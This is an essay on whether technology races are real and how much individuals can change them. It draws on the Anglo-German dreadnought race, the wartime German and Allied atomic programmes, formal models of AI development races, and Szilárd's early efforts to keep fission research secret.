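# Are technology races real? Historical cases, and how much individuals could change them

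## What counts as a race and what counts as influence

A technology race is a contest in which each side pursues the same goal, speeds up because of the other, and gains much by finishing first or staying ahead. Governments, scientists and companies have often defended dangerous work by saying that they were in a race and that a rival would get there first if they stopped. Physicists gave this reason for building the atomic bomb during the Second World War, American officials gave it for long-range missiles in the 1950s, and people who run AI companies give it today.

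People who make this claim often add that they would rather stop. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why coordination should be so hard. People make the same argument about states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the argument that the United States falls behind if it stops work on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work) while China continues.

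The claim packs together several assertions that can be true or false separately, and it helps to take them apart:

1. Is the rival pursuing the same goal?
2. Does each side speed up because of the other?
3. Does finishing first matter?
4. Would the work go slower without the rival?

If a rival in the same field has a smaller goal, there is no race. A sprint is a crash programme that one side runs far faster than it otherwise would, whether or not anyone else is doing the same, so a sprint can happen without a race.

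Analysts have long disputed whether rivals' arms programmes are really responses to each other. The theory of action and reaction holds that they mainly are. In *Understanding the Arms Race*, Gray (1982) took up the strategist Albert Wohlstetter's doubts about the term "arms race" and suggested that it may be mainly a metaphor. In his view, the Soviet Union and the United States did respond to each other's total spending and to fine tactical detail, but much less to each other's particular major weapons.

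*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a race needs a definite end state, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, the end state it considers is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Without such an advantage, the loser can catch up in time. This seems too strict as a general definition, since a country can gain a great deal by staying ahead in a contest that has no finish line. But anyone who claims that second place would be fatal should have to show that the contest has such an end state.

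Asking what would happen without the rival also helps avoid mistaking project momentum for a race. Project momentum is the tendency of large programmes to continue after their original reason has gone, because they have acquired contractors, staff whose careers depend on them, and political supporters. A programme can respond to a rival in many details and still have enough support at home to carry on at nearly the same pace if the rival vanished.

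### The Anglo-German naval race

The battleship-building contest between Britain and Germany from 1906 to 1912 passes most of these tests, and its records also contain a false alarm. 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), by the historian Dirk Bönker, traces the contest to the German navy laws of 1898 and 1900. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the policy, wanted a fleet about two-thirds the size of Britain's. He expected such a fleet to have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea and to press Britain into accepting Germany as an equal world power.

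In 1906 the Royal Navy introduced HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so successful that observers began to compare navies by counting ships of its type. Germany added the type to its own building programme, which provided for three large ships a year under a 1906 law and four under a 1908 law.

Britain openly set its targets by the German fleet. Reginald McKenna, the minister responsible for the navy, presented his budget to Parliament on 16 March 1909. He said the limits of the British navy must be "fixed by the progress of foreign Powers", and he took Germany as the standard (Hansard, 1909). A year earlier the government had expected Germany to have nine dreadnoughts (a count that includes the faster battlecruisers) early in 1911, against Britain's twelve. Now McKenna had information that German firms were already collecting materials and making guns for four ships from the next year's programme.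 He reckoned that Germany might complete 13 during 1911, and could have 17 by April 1912 if it hurried the following four as well. He proposed to lay down four ships and asked for power to order parts for four more, which would give Britain 20.

He admitted to the House that the government no longer knew how fast Germany was building ships, though it could see Germany's capacity to build them. Two years before, Germany had almost no slipways large enough for a dreadnought. By 1909 it had 14, with three more under construction.

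The feared ships did not come on that timetable. The German government declared that it would not accelerate and would not have 13 dreadnoughts until the end of 1912. In August 1909, a member of Parliament asked whether the Foreign Secretary still accepted that declaration as made in good faith (Hansard, 1909). The following March, Hansard (1910) gives the official German completion dates as June to August 1911 for four ships and 8 April 1912 for two more. With five earlier ships due by the end of 1910, Germany would have nine at the start of April 1912 and eleven a week later, compared with the 17 McKenna had feared. The four ships he had expected in the autumn of 1910 were due about eight months later, which was also later than the February 1911 date the Admiralty had assumed before the alarm.

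So the scare of 1909 was a perceived gap, a belief that the rival is ahead or about to be. Like many such beliefs, it had some basis in fact. As The Spectator (1909) summarised McKenna's case, Germany had ordered four battleships early and had already laid the keel of one. The Admiralty inferred from these early orders that the ships would be finished early. Britain was racing against a real programme, but a slower one than it feared.

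Britain clearly won the contest, entering the war in 1914 with 45 dreadnoughts in service or under construction to Germany's 26. Bönker judges that the outcome was settled almost as soon as the contest began, because Britain could raise the money and Germany, for domestic political reasons, found that increasingly difficult. Talks on a limit failed, including those held when the British war minister, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin in February 1912.

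Britain and Germany both wanted strength in the same kind of ship in the same waters, though Britain wanted superiority and Germany wanted enough to be worth bargaining with. Staying ahead mattered enormously to Britain, an island that depended on sea trade. Each side reacted to the other, but Britain reacted more. British building after 1908 closely followed the German count, while Germany adopted the dreadnought type after Britain introduced it but built to a schedule fixed by law. The British government had planned two large ships in 1908 and asked for as many as eight in 1909, which suggests that Britain would have built far fewer without Germany. However, British planners had worried mainly about France and Russia until after 1906, and many historians of the Royal Navy now play down how central Germany was to British policy.

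The mood of 1909 also illustrates the security dilemma, a term that the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950 and Robert Jervis developed in 1978. What one state does to feel safer makes another feel less safe, so both arm, even if neither wants a war. Britain suspected that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding, so it built more ships. Germans feared an imminent British strike, and a larger British fleet could only make that fear more plausible. A government cannot tell what another intends from the ships it builds, and if it waits for proof, it may wait too long. If there is a way out, it usually involves verification, some way for each side to check what the other is doing. Without it, a truthful declaration like the German one of 1909 is hard to tell from a lie.

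### A rule for deciding whether to sprint

A simple rule makes the reasoning behind a sprint explicit. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is sprinting, *q* the chance that your own sprint changes who is first, *L* the loss if the rival wins, and *C* the harm done by sprinting, including accidents, money and whatever follows from having the technology sooner. Then sprint if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*.

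The left side is the loss that a sprint is expected to prevent. The harm on the right occurs even if the rival turns out to be doing nothing.

Suppose that *L* is 100 and *C* is 10, measured in the same unit, and *q* is 0.5. The rule then favours a sprint whenever *p* exceeds 10 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 0.2. Someone who thinks the rival is probably idle can therefore still have good reason to sprint, and it would be unfair to call that person irrational when the archives later show that there was no rival programme.

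At *p* = 0.3, sprinting is worth 15 − 10 = 5. Now suppose that it is possible to find out the truth first. Three times in ten the rival is sprinting, and a sprint in reply is worth 50 − 10 = 40. Seven times in ten it is not, and the right choice is to do nothing, at no cost. The average is 0.3 × 40 = 12. Knowing the truth therefore adds 7, which is more than the whole value of the sprint. Other values of *p* give the following:

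| Chance that the rival is sprinting | Best choice without checking | Its value | Value if you learn the truth first | Worth of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Hold back | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.2 | Either | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.3 | Sprint | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| 0.6 | Sprint | 20 | 24 | 4 |
| 0.9 | Sprint | 35 | 36 | 1 |

Information is most valuable near the threshold, where the decision could easily go the other way, and least valuable to someone who is already nearly sure with good reason. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion from history, without the arithmetic. In practice, nobody learns the truth for certain. Inquiry takes time, during which a real rival gains ground, and an intelligence estimate (a government's official judgment of what a rival has or will have) can be too high or too low. The delay and the risk of error both reduce the 7.

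A larger fault in the rule is that it treats *p* as fixed, when your own sprint can raise it. With the same numbers, suppose that a sprinting rival finishes first three times in four if you hold back and one time in four if you sprint too, which is one way for *q* to be 0.5. Suppose also that your sprint has a 30 per cent chance of provoking an otherwise idle rival to sprint. The added expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.25 × 100, or 5.25. That exceeds the gain of 5, so the sprint is no longer worth making.

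Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against the case for racing to AGI. Its supporters, they say, see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In their illustration, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and the other side gets nothing. They reply that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, but that such certainty is implausible and that a state can influence its opponent through deterrence or offers of cooperation. They also dispute the payoffs, because a race raises the chance of a catastrophe that would harm the winner too. How much one side's sprint provoked its rival varies from case to case and has to be established from evidence.

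### Formal models of races

Free, accurate information never hurts a single decision-maker on average, because they can ignore it, but it can hurt when several parties learn about one another and adjust. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the standard demonstration. Its model was written with AI in mind but is meant to apply to other races with a large prize for the winner.

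In one model of a race, several teams compete to build a powerful machine. Each draws a capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's machine works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 minus *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others pick. Armstrong and colleagues compare what happens when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's.

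Their formulas give these chances of disaster with two teams:

| Setting | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everybody's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (*e* = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, capability matters little (*e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Both settings are safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they then have less to gain by cutting corners. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take more risks, and the danger is greatest when every team is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often than every team being weak. But the lower row is an exception to the headline result that more knowledge means more danger, because publishing everyone's capability is safer there than letting each team know only its own.

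Later work has narrowed the result. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop the assumption that the team with the top score is certain to win, and add a "decisiveness" parameter for how much a small lead improves the odds. When research is a matter of luck, cutting corners does little to improve a team's chances, and both sides stay careful even if they know they are nearly level. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if the race is highly decisive. In their plotted example, where capability ranges from 0 to 1.44, the threshold is a decisiveness of 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 in net performance would give the leader about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

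Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical programmes, one for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private knowledge. South Africa's secret nuclear weapons programme, for example, did not set off a race because rivals could not see how far the work had got. Four chosen examples do not test the model. In a plain-language summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against changing one's views too much because of any single model, including theirs.

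These results are consistent with the worked example. The models assume that every party is racing, so nobody in them can discover that there is no race, which is the information that was worth 7 in the example. Learning that a rival is close behind may make things worse, but learning that the rival never started can be dangerous only if somebody then exploits the rival's absence.

A race can also depend on how quickly each side learns that the other has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that push a technology forward. Each can stop for good, and every advance adds to the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. When each firm is moderately confident that the other is the kind that would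 stop, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than go first. Fudenberg and Koh find that detection has to become faster still before stopping can be sustained.

Models disagree about whether a bigger shared danger makes the parties more careful, because they make different assumptions. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the fear of coming second destroys the value of waiting, and players race however large the catastrophe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and watch each other, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the risk from running ahead of safety is low, only racing is stable. If it is high, the leader pauses to let safety catch up, and this pattern is stable. In between, either can happen.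 Pausing is harder to sustain when a firm's internal progress becomes visible only after a delay. Roussel and colleagues, who model states that simply choose between racing and pausing, also find that pausing becomes rational once losing control of the technology would be harmful enough, and that doubt about whether superintelligence is attainable makes a pause possible in more cases.

Safety warnings can intensify a race. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) presents a model in which a laboratory that publishes a verifiable hazard also reveals how advanced its work is, which prompts competitors to speed up. In the model, voluntary warnings still lower the expected risk of an accident because they also reach people who can reduce the harm.

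These results all follow from assumptions about how rational players behave, and there is less evidence from real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This is somewhat at odds with the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), in which a laggard holds back from a risky technology unless it catches up, provided that its rivals are only moderately hostile or it is not very capable. The participants were not heads of government, but the experiment gives some reason to worry that believing they are behind, rightly or wrongly, leads people to drop precautions.

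### Individual influence

A person's influence on a technology is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had that person not acted. The person may change whether the technology arrives, when it arrives, or how it arrives, which includes who controls it, what limits apply and how carefully its makers proceed. Fame is a poor guide to influence. If a colleague would have written the same famous memorandum six months later, its author moved events forward by about six months.

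Tirpitz seems to have been easier to replace as the architect of the German battle fleet than as an obstacle to an agreement with Britain. He had the support of an emperor who loved ships, an enthusiastic middle class and a growing naval industry, and Germany might well have built a large navy under someone else. But according to 1914-1918-online, successive chancellors and most of the civilian foreign policy elite wanted an agreement with Britain, and Tirpitz had the power to block one. The two countries might not have reached a deal even without him, since Britain insisted on keeping a clear superiority and neither country would negotiate the essentials of its building programme.

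Influence over starting, stopping and steering a programme should be judged separately. A few people may be able to start one by persuading a single government at the right moment, and their influence can be measured by how much later the programme would have begun without them. Stopping one means overcoming its momentum and often requires unilateral restraint, which is stopping or slowing without a promise that the rival will do the same. McKenna's government believed that it had tried this. He told the Commons in 1909 that Britain had sought to check the pace of building "by example as well as by precept" and had failed.

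Steering means changing a programme's course without stopping it. Haldane tried to steer when he visited Berlin to seek a limit on fleets that both countries would go on building. People also steer when they press for safer designs or for a say in how a weapon is used. An official can steer a decision by finding out what the rival is really doing before the money is committed. In the worked example with *p* at 0.3, that inquiry was worth more than the sprint.

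## The German atomic project that Allied scientists thought they were racing

In 1942 the United States committed to building an atomic bomb without knowing whether Germany was building one. Germany was an obvious rival, since its chemists had discovered nuclear fission and its army had opened the world's first military office for nuclear energy. But that same year, German officials decided that a bomb would take too long. The Allies were not confident of this until more than two years later.

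### From fission to a small reactor project

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, bombarded uranium with slow neutrons and found barium, an element about half as heavy. Within weeks the physicist Lise Meitner, in exile in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus was splitting and releasing a great deal of energy. In March 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie reported from Paris that each split also frees several neutrons, which could split more nuclei in a chain reaction.

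German officials took an interest almost at once. *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) describes how the chemist Paul Harteck wrote to the Army Ordnance Office in April 1939 about a possible new explosive. Harteck later explained that scientific research had no other support at the time. Just before the war, the Army took over a civilian research group and put Kurt Diebner, a junior physicist, in charge. The scientists he brought together became known as the Uranium Club. Their intellectual leader was Werner Heisenberg, a theoretical physicist and Nobel laureate.

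Heisenberg set out the basic theory in December 1939. A reactor could run on ordinary uranium if heavy water or very pure carbon slowed the neutrons down. An explosive would need almost pure uranium-235, an isotope that makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Uranium-235 is chemically identical to the common isotope, uranium-238, and only about 1 per cent lighter, so separating them takes a huge number of small steps. Heisenberg thought separation would take an enormous effort, if it was possible at all. General Emil Leeb, who ran the Ordnance Office from 1940, recalled after the war that his office had not expected a bomb before the war ended.

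An easier route appeared in the summer of 1940. An American paper showed that uranium-238 turns into a new, long-lived element, number 94, after it absorbs a neutron. Physicists could infer that this element, later called plutonium, would split much as uranium-235 does, and chemists could extract it from used reactor fuel without separating isotopes. The Uranium Club read the paper and did almost nothing about it. In February 1942 an Army review praised plutonium in its introduction and conclusion. But Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, found that the review's technical chapters reported no work on plutonium or on the physics of an explosion.

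By then the Army was giving up the project. The invasion of the Soviet Union was going badly, and in December 1941 the Ordnance Office decided to concentrate on work that would yield results within about nine months. It handed the uranium project back to the civilian research council. Some officers were still curious about a bomb, and in June 1942 the new armaments minister, Albert Speer, met generals and scientists to discuss it. The meeting convinced him that no bomb would be ready during the war, and he backed the V-2 rocket instead.

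What remained was a modest study of reactors. In the spring of 1942 an experiment in Leipzig had produced about 1 per cent more neutrons than its source put in, which roughly matched American progress at the time. The Americans then pulled far ahead. The following comparison comes mainly from Popp and colleagues:

| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | About 10 million marks ($2–4 million, depending on the exchange rate) | About $2 billion |
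| Workforce | Under 100 | About 125,000 at its peak in 1944 |
| Uranium metal | About 14 tonnes made during the whole war | About 100 tonnes in one pilot reactor |
| Heavy water in a single reactor experiment | About 1.4 tonnes (1945) | About 6.3 tonnes (1944) |
| First self-sustaining chain reaction | None | December 1942 |

A determined German project that started by mid-1940 might just have produced a few atomic bombs in 1944, but Germany had recently defeated France and its leaders saw no need for one. Popp and colleagues conclude that a uranium bomb was out of reach. The American uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost about $1.2 billion, or 3 billion marks at the 1940 exchange rate, which was one and a half times the cost of the whole V-2 programme. The plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, cost about $390 million, or 1 billion marks, which was not impossible for Germany.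 A reactor makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt, so a 100-megawatt reactor would have taken 80 days to make the 6 kilograms needed for a bomb. But Germany had no working reactor of any size, and it would have had to hide the reactor and the chemical plant from Allied bombers.

### Why Germany did not try for a bomb

After the war in Europe, the British held ten of the German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded them. German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* contains their conversations of 6 and 7 August 1945, when they learned about Hiroshima. They argued late into the night about why they had not built a bomb themselves, and historians still debate the explanations they gave.

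Several of them blamed cost and time. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had "the moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 workers. Diebner said that officials had wanted immediate results. Erich Bagge thought that if Germany had spent 10 billion marks and failed, every physicist would have been beheaded. Gottstein, who defends Heisenberg's wartime conduct, accepts much the same explanation, that a bomb was possible in principle but impracticable during the war. This fits what the Army and Speer did at the time. But the scientists were pessimistic because uranium isotopes were hard to separate, and nobody had seriously studied the cheaper plutonium route.

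The recordings also show how little the Germans knew about bombs. Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news, and Hahn said he had not expected a bomb for another twenty years. Heisenberg then tried to work out the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, and his answer was so wrong that it seems he had probably never tried before. In Britain, Frisch and another refugee physicist, Rudolf Peierls, had set out the essentials in a memorandum they wrote in a few days in March 1940. They saw that a bomb must use fast neutrons, because with slow ones the uranium blows itself apart before much of it has split.

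By mid-1942, British and American reports had covered critical mass, explosive yield and the danger of premature detonation. Nobody in Germany wrote an equivalent. The historian Mark Walker has argued that nobody in Britain or America fully understood bomb physics at that point either, but Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's latest book, rejects the comparison because of those reports. German ignorance may have been as much a result of the decision not to pursue a bomb as a cause of it, since Heisenberg's job was to design a reactor and no one had asked him for a bomb.

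The most contested explanation is that the scientists held back on moral grounds. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg, said that evening that the physicists had not wanted to succeed, "on principle". Hahn answered, "I don't believe that but I am thankful we didn't succeed." Bagge later called Weizsäcker's claim absurd if applied to the whole group, and recalled a meeting in September 1939 at which senior physicists had insisted that the work must be done. *Bomb Apologetics*, an article in *Physics Today*, calls the moral explanation "self-serving". The men did have reputations to protect, but they also feared that Germans at home would treat them as saboteurs, which gave them a reason to keep quiet about any reluctance.

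Popp and de Klerk make the best case for deliberate restraint. They list twelve oddities of the project and note that all of them caused delay. In 1940, for instance, Harteck planned a cheap experiment that needed 12 to 20 tonnes of uranium oxide, but his colleagues sent him only 185 kilograms. Heisenberg turned down Speer's offer to build cyclotrons, which could have made the first traces of plutonium, and helped stop the seizure of one in Copenhagen. Popp and de Klerk infer that both Heisenberg and the Ordnance Office avoided any success that might tempt politicians to order a bomb.

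The pattern does not establish this, because a neglected project with quarrelling leaders would also suffer one delay after another. The choice of heavy water over carbon no longer seems odd, either. In 2023 Popp and de Klerk found no good scientific reason for it, but in their 2026 article with Reed they call it correct, because German graphite was too impure. On the scientists' motives, they write only that "we will never know".

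The forecast that a bomb would come too late seems enough to explain the decision of 1942. Ignorance explains why nobody challenged the forecast, and a lack of enthusiasm, whether moral or not, may help explain the ignorance. Walker says that whether the Germans tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means. In his view, the scientists did what they could with what they had, but the German state never attempted the industrial effort that a bomb required. The state's decision is the one that matters in judging whether there was a race.

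### What the Allies knew, and when

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. Heisenberg had stayed in Germany, and by mid-1940 Germany controlled the world's only large heavy-water plant, in Norway, and a large stock of uranium in Belgium. Many of those who raised the alarm, including Leo Szilárd, were Jewish refugees who knew how able their former colleagues were. One of them, Eugene Wigner, warned that Germany could have six plutonium bombs before the end of 1942.

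By 1942 Allied scientists were more afraid of a German bomb, though they had no more evidence of one. That June Arthur Compton, who directed reactor research in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. He had assumed that the Germans would do what he would in their place. The assumption helped his case for speeding up the American work, though he also asked for better intelligence.

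Some of the missing evidence was in libraries. Peierls went through German physics journals in the first years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. The scientists Germany would have needed were publishing on other subjects and apparently had plenty of time to do so. In August 1942 he and Klaus Fuchs, a colleague who was secretly spying for the Soviet Union, wrote a report that also showed little alarm. Soviet scientists drew the same conclusion from a wartime book on cosmic rays that Heisenberg had edited. The Americans, according to Popp and colleagues, probably never studied the German journals systematically. Publications could be a trick, as Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, warned about one German paper in 1944. But reading them took very little effort, and in 1942 the findings could still have influenced how much the United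 States spent.

Britain also had a spy in Germany, the scientific editor Paul Rosbaud. *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account from Military History Now, says that by the summer of 1942 the British knew that Norwegian heavy water was going to several separate laboratories, which suggested experiments rather than production. It argues that Washington might have been spared the race if Britain had shared this. That seems optimistic, given how the Americans reacted to stronger evidence later. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress, and it told the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Its head, General Leslie Groves, replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German atomic weapon was unlikely, but could not treat this as final while reports of German uranium supplies remained unexplained.

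Groves had a point, because failing to find a programme does not prove that none exists. But only the occupation of Germany could meet his standard of proof. He had set up a dedicated intelligence group only in late 1943, more than a year after taking charge.

Senior officials, meanwhile, were becoming less worried. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told selected members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was telling some of them that there had been a race early on.

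The best evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies across Europe. Samuel Goudsmit was its scientific head. In late November 1944, after the mission reached Strasbourg, where Weizsäcker had been a professor, Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. He based this on captured papers, laboratory inspections, interviews and tests of river water. Groves received the finding but was not fully convinced until the Allies had seized the remaining German scientists and materials in the spring of 1945. Scientists at Los Alamos seem to have understood by the end of 1944 that Germany was no longer the target, but only Joseph Rotblat left.

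### Why the work continued

When Goudsmit reached his conclusion, the American plants were just starting up. One of Hanford's three reactors had started in September 1944, and the other two followed in December and February. The largest uranium plant at Oak Ridge received its first gas in January 1945. Stopping would have meant abandoning an immense investment months before it produced anything. Los Alamos had about 2,500 people at its peak, and by the time of Hiroshima its scientists were considering a more efficient design that combined uranium and plutonium. Groves wanted to keep to the proven designs while the war lasted. On 30 July 1945 he expected to have about a dozen bombs by the end of the year.

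The project continued partly through momentum, but the United States was also still at war with Japan. As early as June 1943, Vannevar Bush, the government's chief organiser of wartime science, had told President Roosevelt that the emphasis of the work would shift if they meant to use the bomb against Japan. At that point a German bomb was still the main concern. Wellerstein describes a gradual change from a deterrent against a German bomb to a weapon for use against a country that had none. Japan's own project had about 100 researchers but nothing that could produce a bomb. The remaining doubt about Germany was convenient for Groves, because even a small chance of a Nazi bomb could justify almost any effort.

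### Would the bomb have come a decade later?

*Are you really in a race?* suggests, without giving a calculation, that the atomic scientists brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. It argues that the United States would not have rushed to build a bomb unless scientists had pressed for the effort and joined it, and that after the war a government would have struggled to justify spending 0.4 per cent of national income on one in a single year.

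The main evidence against so long a delay is the British MAUD report of 1941. The MAUD Committee, which Britain set up in response to the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, found that a bomb made from uranium-235 could work. A draft reached Bush and his deputy James Conant in July 1941, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts, but Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, had filed his copy away without showing it to his scientists. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes how the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied, and told the American physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results. Lawrence and Oliphant then argued in Washington for a larger effort, which Roosevelt approved in October. The United States spent about $15 million in the three years before major commitment and about $1.8 billion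 in the last three.

Fear of Germany was present throughout those six years. It prompted the letter Einstein signed in 1939, which led to little more than Briggs's slow committee. The change in 1941 was stronger evidence that a bomb would work. A country at war might well have wanted such a weapon even if it had known that Germany was not working on one, and Reed notes that American leaders expanded the programme partly because a bomb could prove decisive in a long war.

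But fear of a Nazi bomb also influenced the MAUD report. Wellerstein describes Frisch and Peierls as deeply worried about one when they wrote the memorandum that led to the report, although Popp and colleagues attribute the pair's work to scientific curiosity. Compton's alarm in 1942 also helped turn research into production.

The budget figure of 0.4 per cent looks right for the peak year. Ord's much lower estimate, about one two-thousandth of national income, is hard to reconcile with spending of nearly $2 billion over three years in an economy of around $200 billion a year. Few peacetime governments would have paid for several methods of separating uranium and a plutonium programme at once, but they would not have needed to. Hanford and Los Alamos together cost less than a quarter of the total, and soon after the war small teams built working uranium centrifuges that were about fifty times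 as efficient as the wartime methods.

Suppose the United States had kept the work small during the war, begun a full programme in 1947 as relations with the Soviet Union collapsed, and taken five years to finish it. The first bomb would have arrived in 1952, seven years later than it did. If the war had given the United States a reason to start sooner, the delay would have been shorter. A delay of several years is therefore easier to defend than a full decade, which would require that neither the war nor the Cold War was a strong enough motive to start earlier. Even a few years could have mattered a great deal. *Are you really in a race?* raises the possibility that a bomb developed after Stalin's death in March 1953 would have had a better chance of coming under international control.

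### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had an official nuclear programme from 1939, and its physicists worked out independently that a bomb needed fast neutrons. The German invasion in 1941 interrupted the work. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, which he took as a sign of secret work. The programme resumed in 1943 under Igor Kurchatov with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, by Ord's count, which made it smaller than the German project. The United States therefore had no rival making an all-out effort to build a bomb during the war, although Soviet spies were already following American progress.

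Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin's government put Lavrentiy Beria, the former head of the secret police, in charge of a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. The programme was short of uranium, and Kurchatov later said that stocks captured in Germany brought forward the first plutonium-producing reactor by about a year. Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who had both worked at Los Alamos, had given the Soviets details of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists copied that design for their first test, on 29 August 1949.

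The speed of the Soviet bomb project surprised almost everyone. At Farm Hall, Weizsäcker and a colleague had guessed that the Russians would need at least ten years, and American estimates were also about a decade. Houghton, in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, describes the shock in September 1949, when the United States discovered the Soviet test.

*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, accepts that American scientists were "surely right" to sprint in 1942, given how little they knew, but argues that the Soviet Union could not have built its own bomb so quickly without the American sprint. This is persuasive about the timing, because the Manhattan Project showed Stalin that a bomb worked and gave him an urgent reason to want one, and his spies obtained a design that his scientists could trust. It is less persuasive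 about why a Soviet programme existed at all. Soviet physicists had started before the United States made its major commitment, they understood the basic physics, and a state of that size would probably have built a bomb eventually. The American project turned a Soviet effort of about fifty people into an urgent national programme, and so helped to produce the kind of rival that American scientists had feared in Germany.

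## The scientists who tried to delay, stop or redirect the atomic bomb

Between 1934 and 1946, several of the physicists who helped to start the atomic bomb programmes also tried to control them through secrecy, letters to heads of government, petitions and lobbying in Congress. One resigned, and at least two gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Leo Szilárd, the Hungarian refugee who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, took part in more of these efforts than anyone else.

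### Keeping fission secret

Szilárd applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and gave it to the British Admiralty two years later so that it would stay secret. Nobody had discovered fission yet, and he did not know which element would work. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) treats the patent as an attempt to control how others would use the idea. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014), the historian says that Szilárd was mainly trying to interest British officials, which he failed to do. In December 1938 Szilárd wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. He cancelled the letter in January, when he heard about fission.

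Szilárd saw at once that a chain reaction might now be possible, and he wanted to keep this from Germany. Enrico Fermi, an Italian refugee at Columbia University in New York, responded to the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!" As Szilárd recalled in *America 1938 through November 1940*, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at ten per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Both Fermi and Szilárd thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a speculative danger and Szilárd by assuming it was real.

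On 2 February 1939 Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris team was likely to look for the neutrons that a chain reaction needs. He said he might cable later to propose withholding results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about the same line of research and did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French assumed Szilárd had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

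The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Szilárd and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, wanted to hold back the results, and Fermi accepted the majority's view until he learned of the French paper. Over the next few weeks Szilárd and his friends put together most of an international pact. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share results privately. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts.

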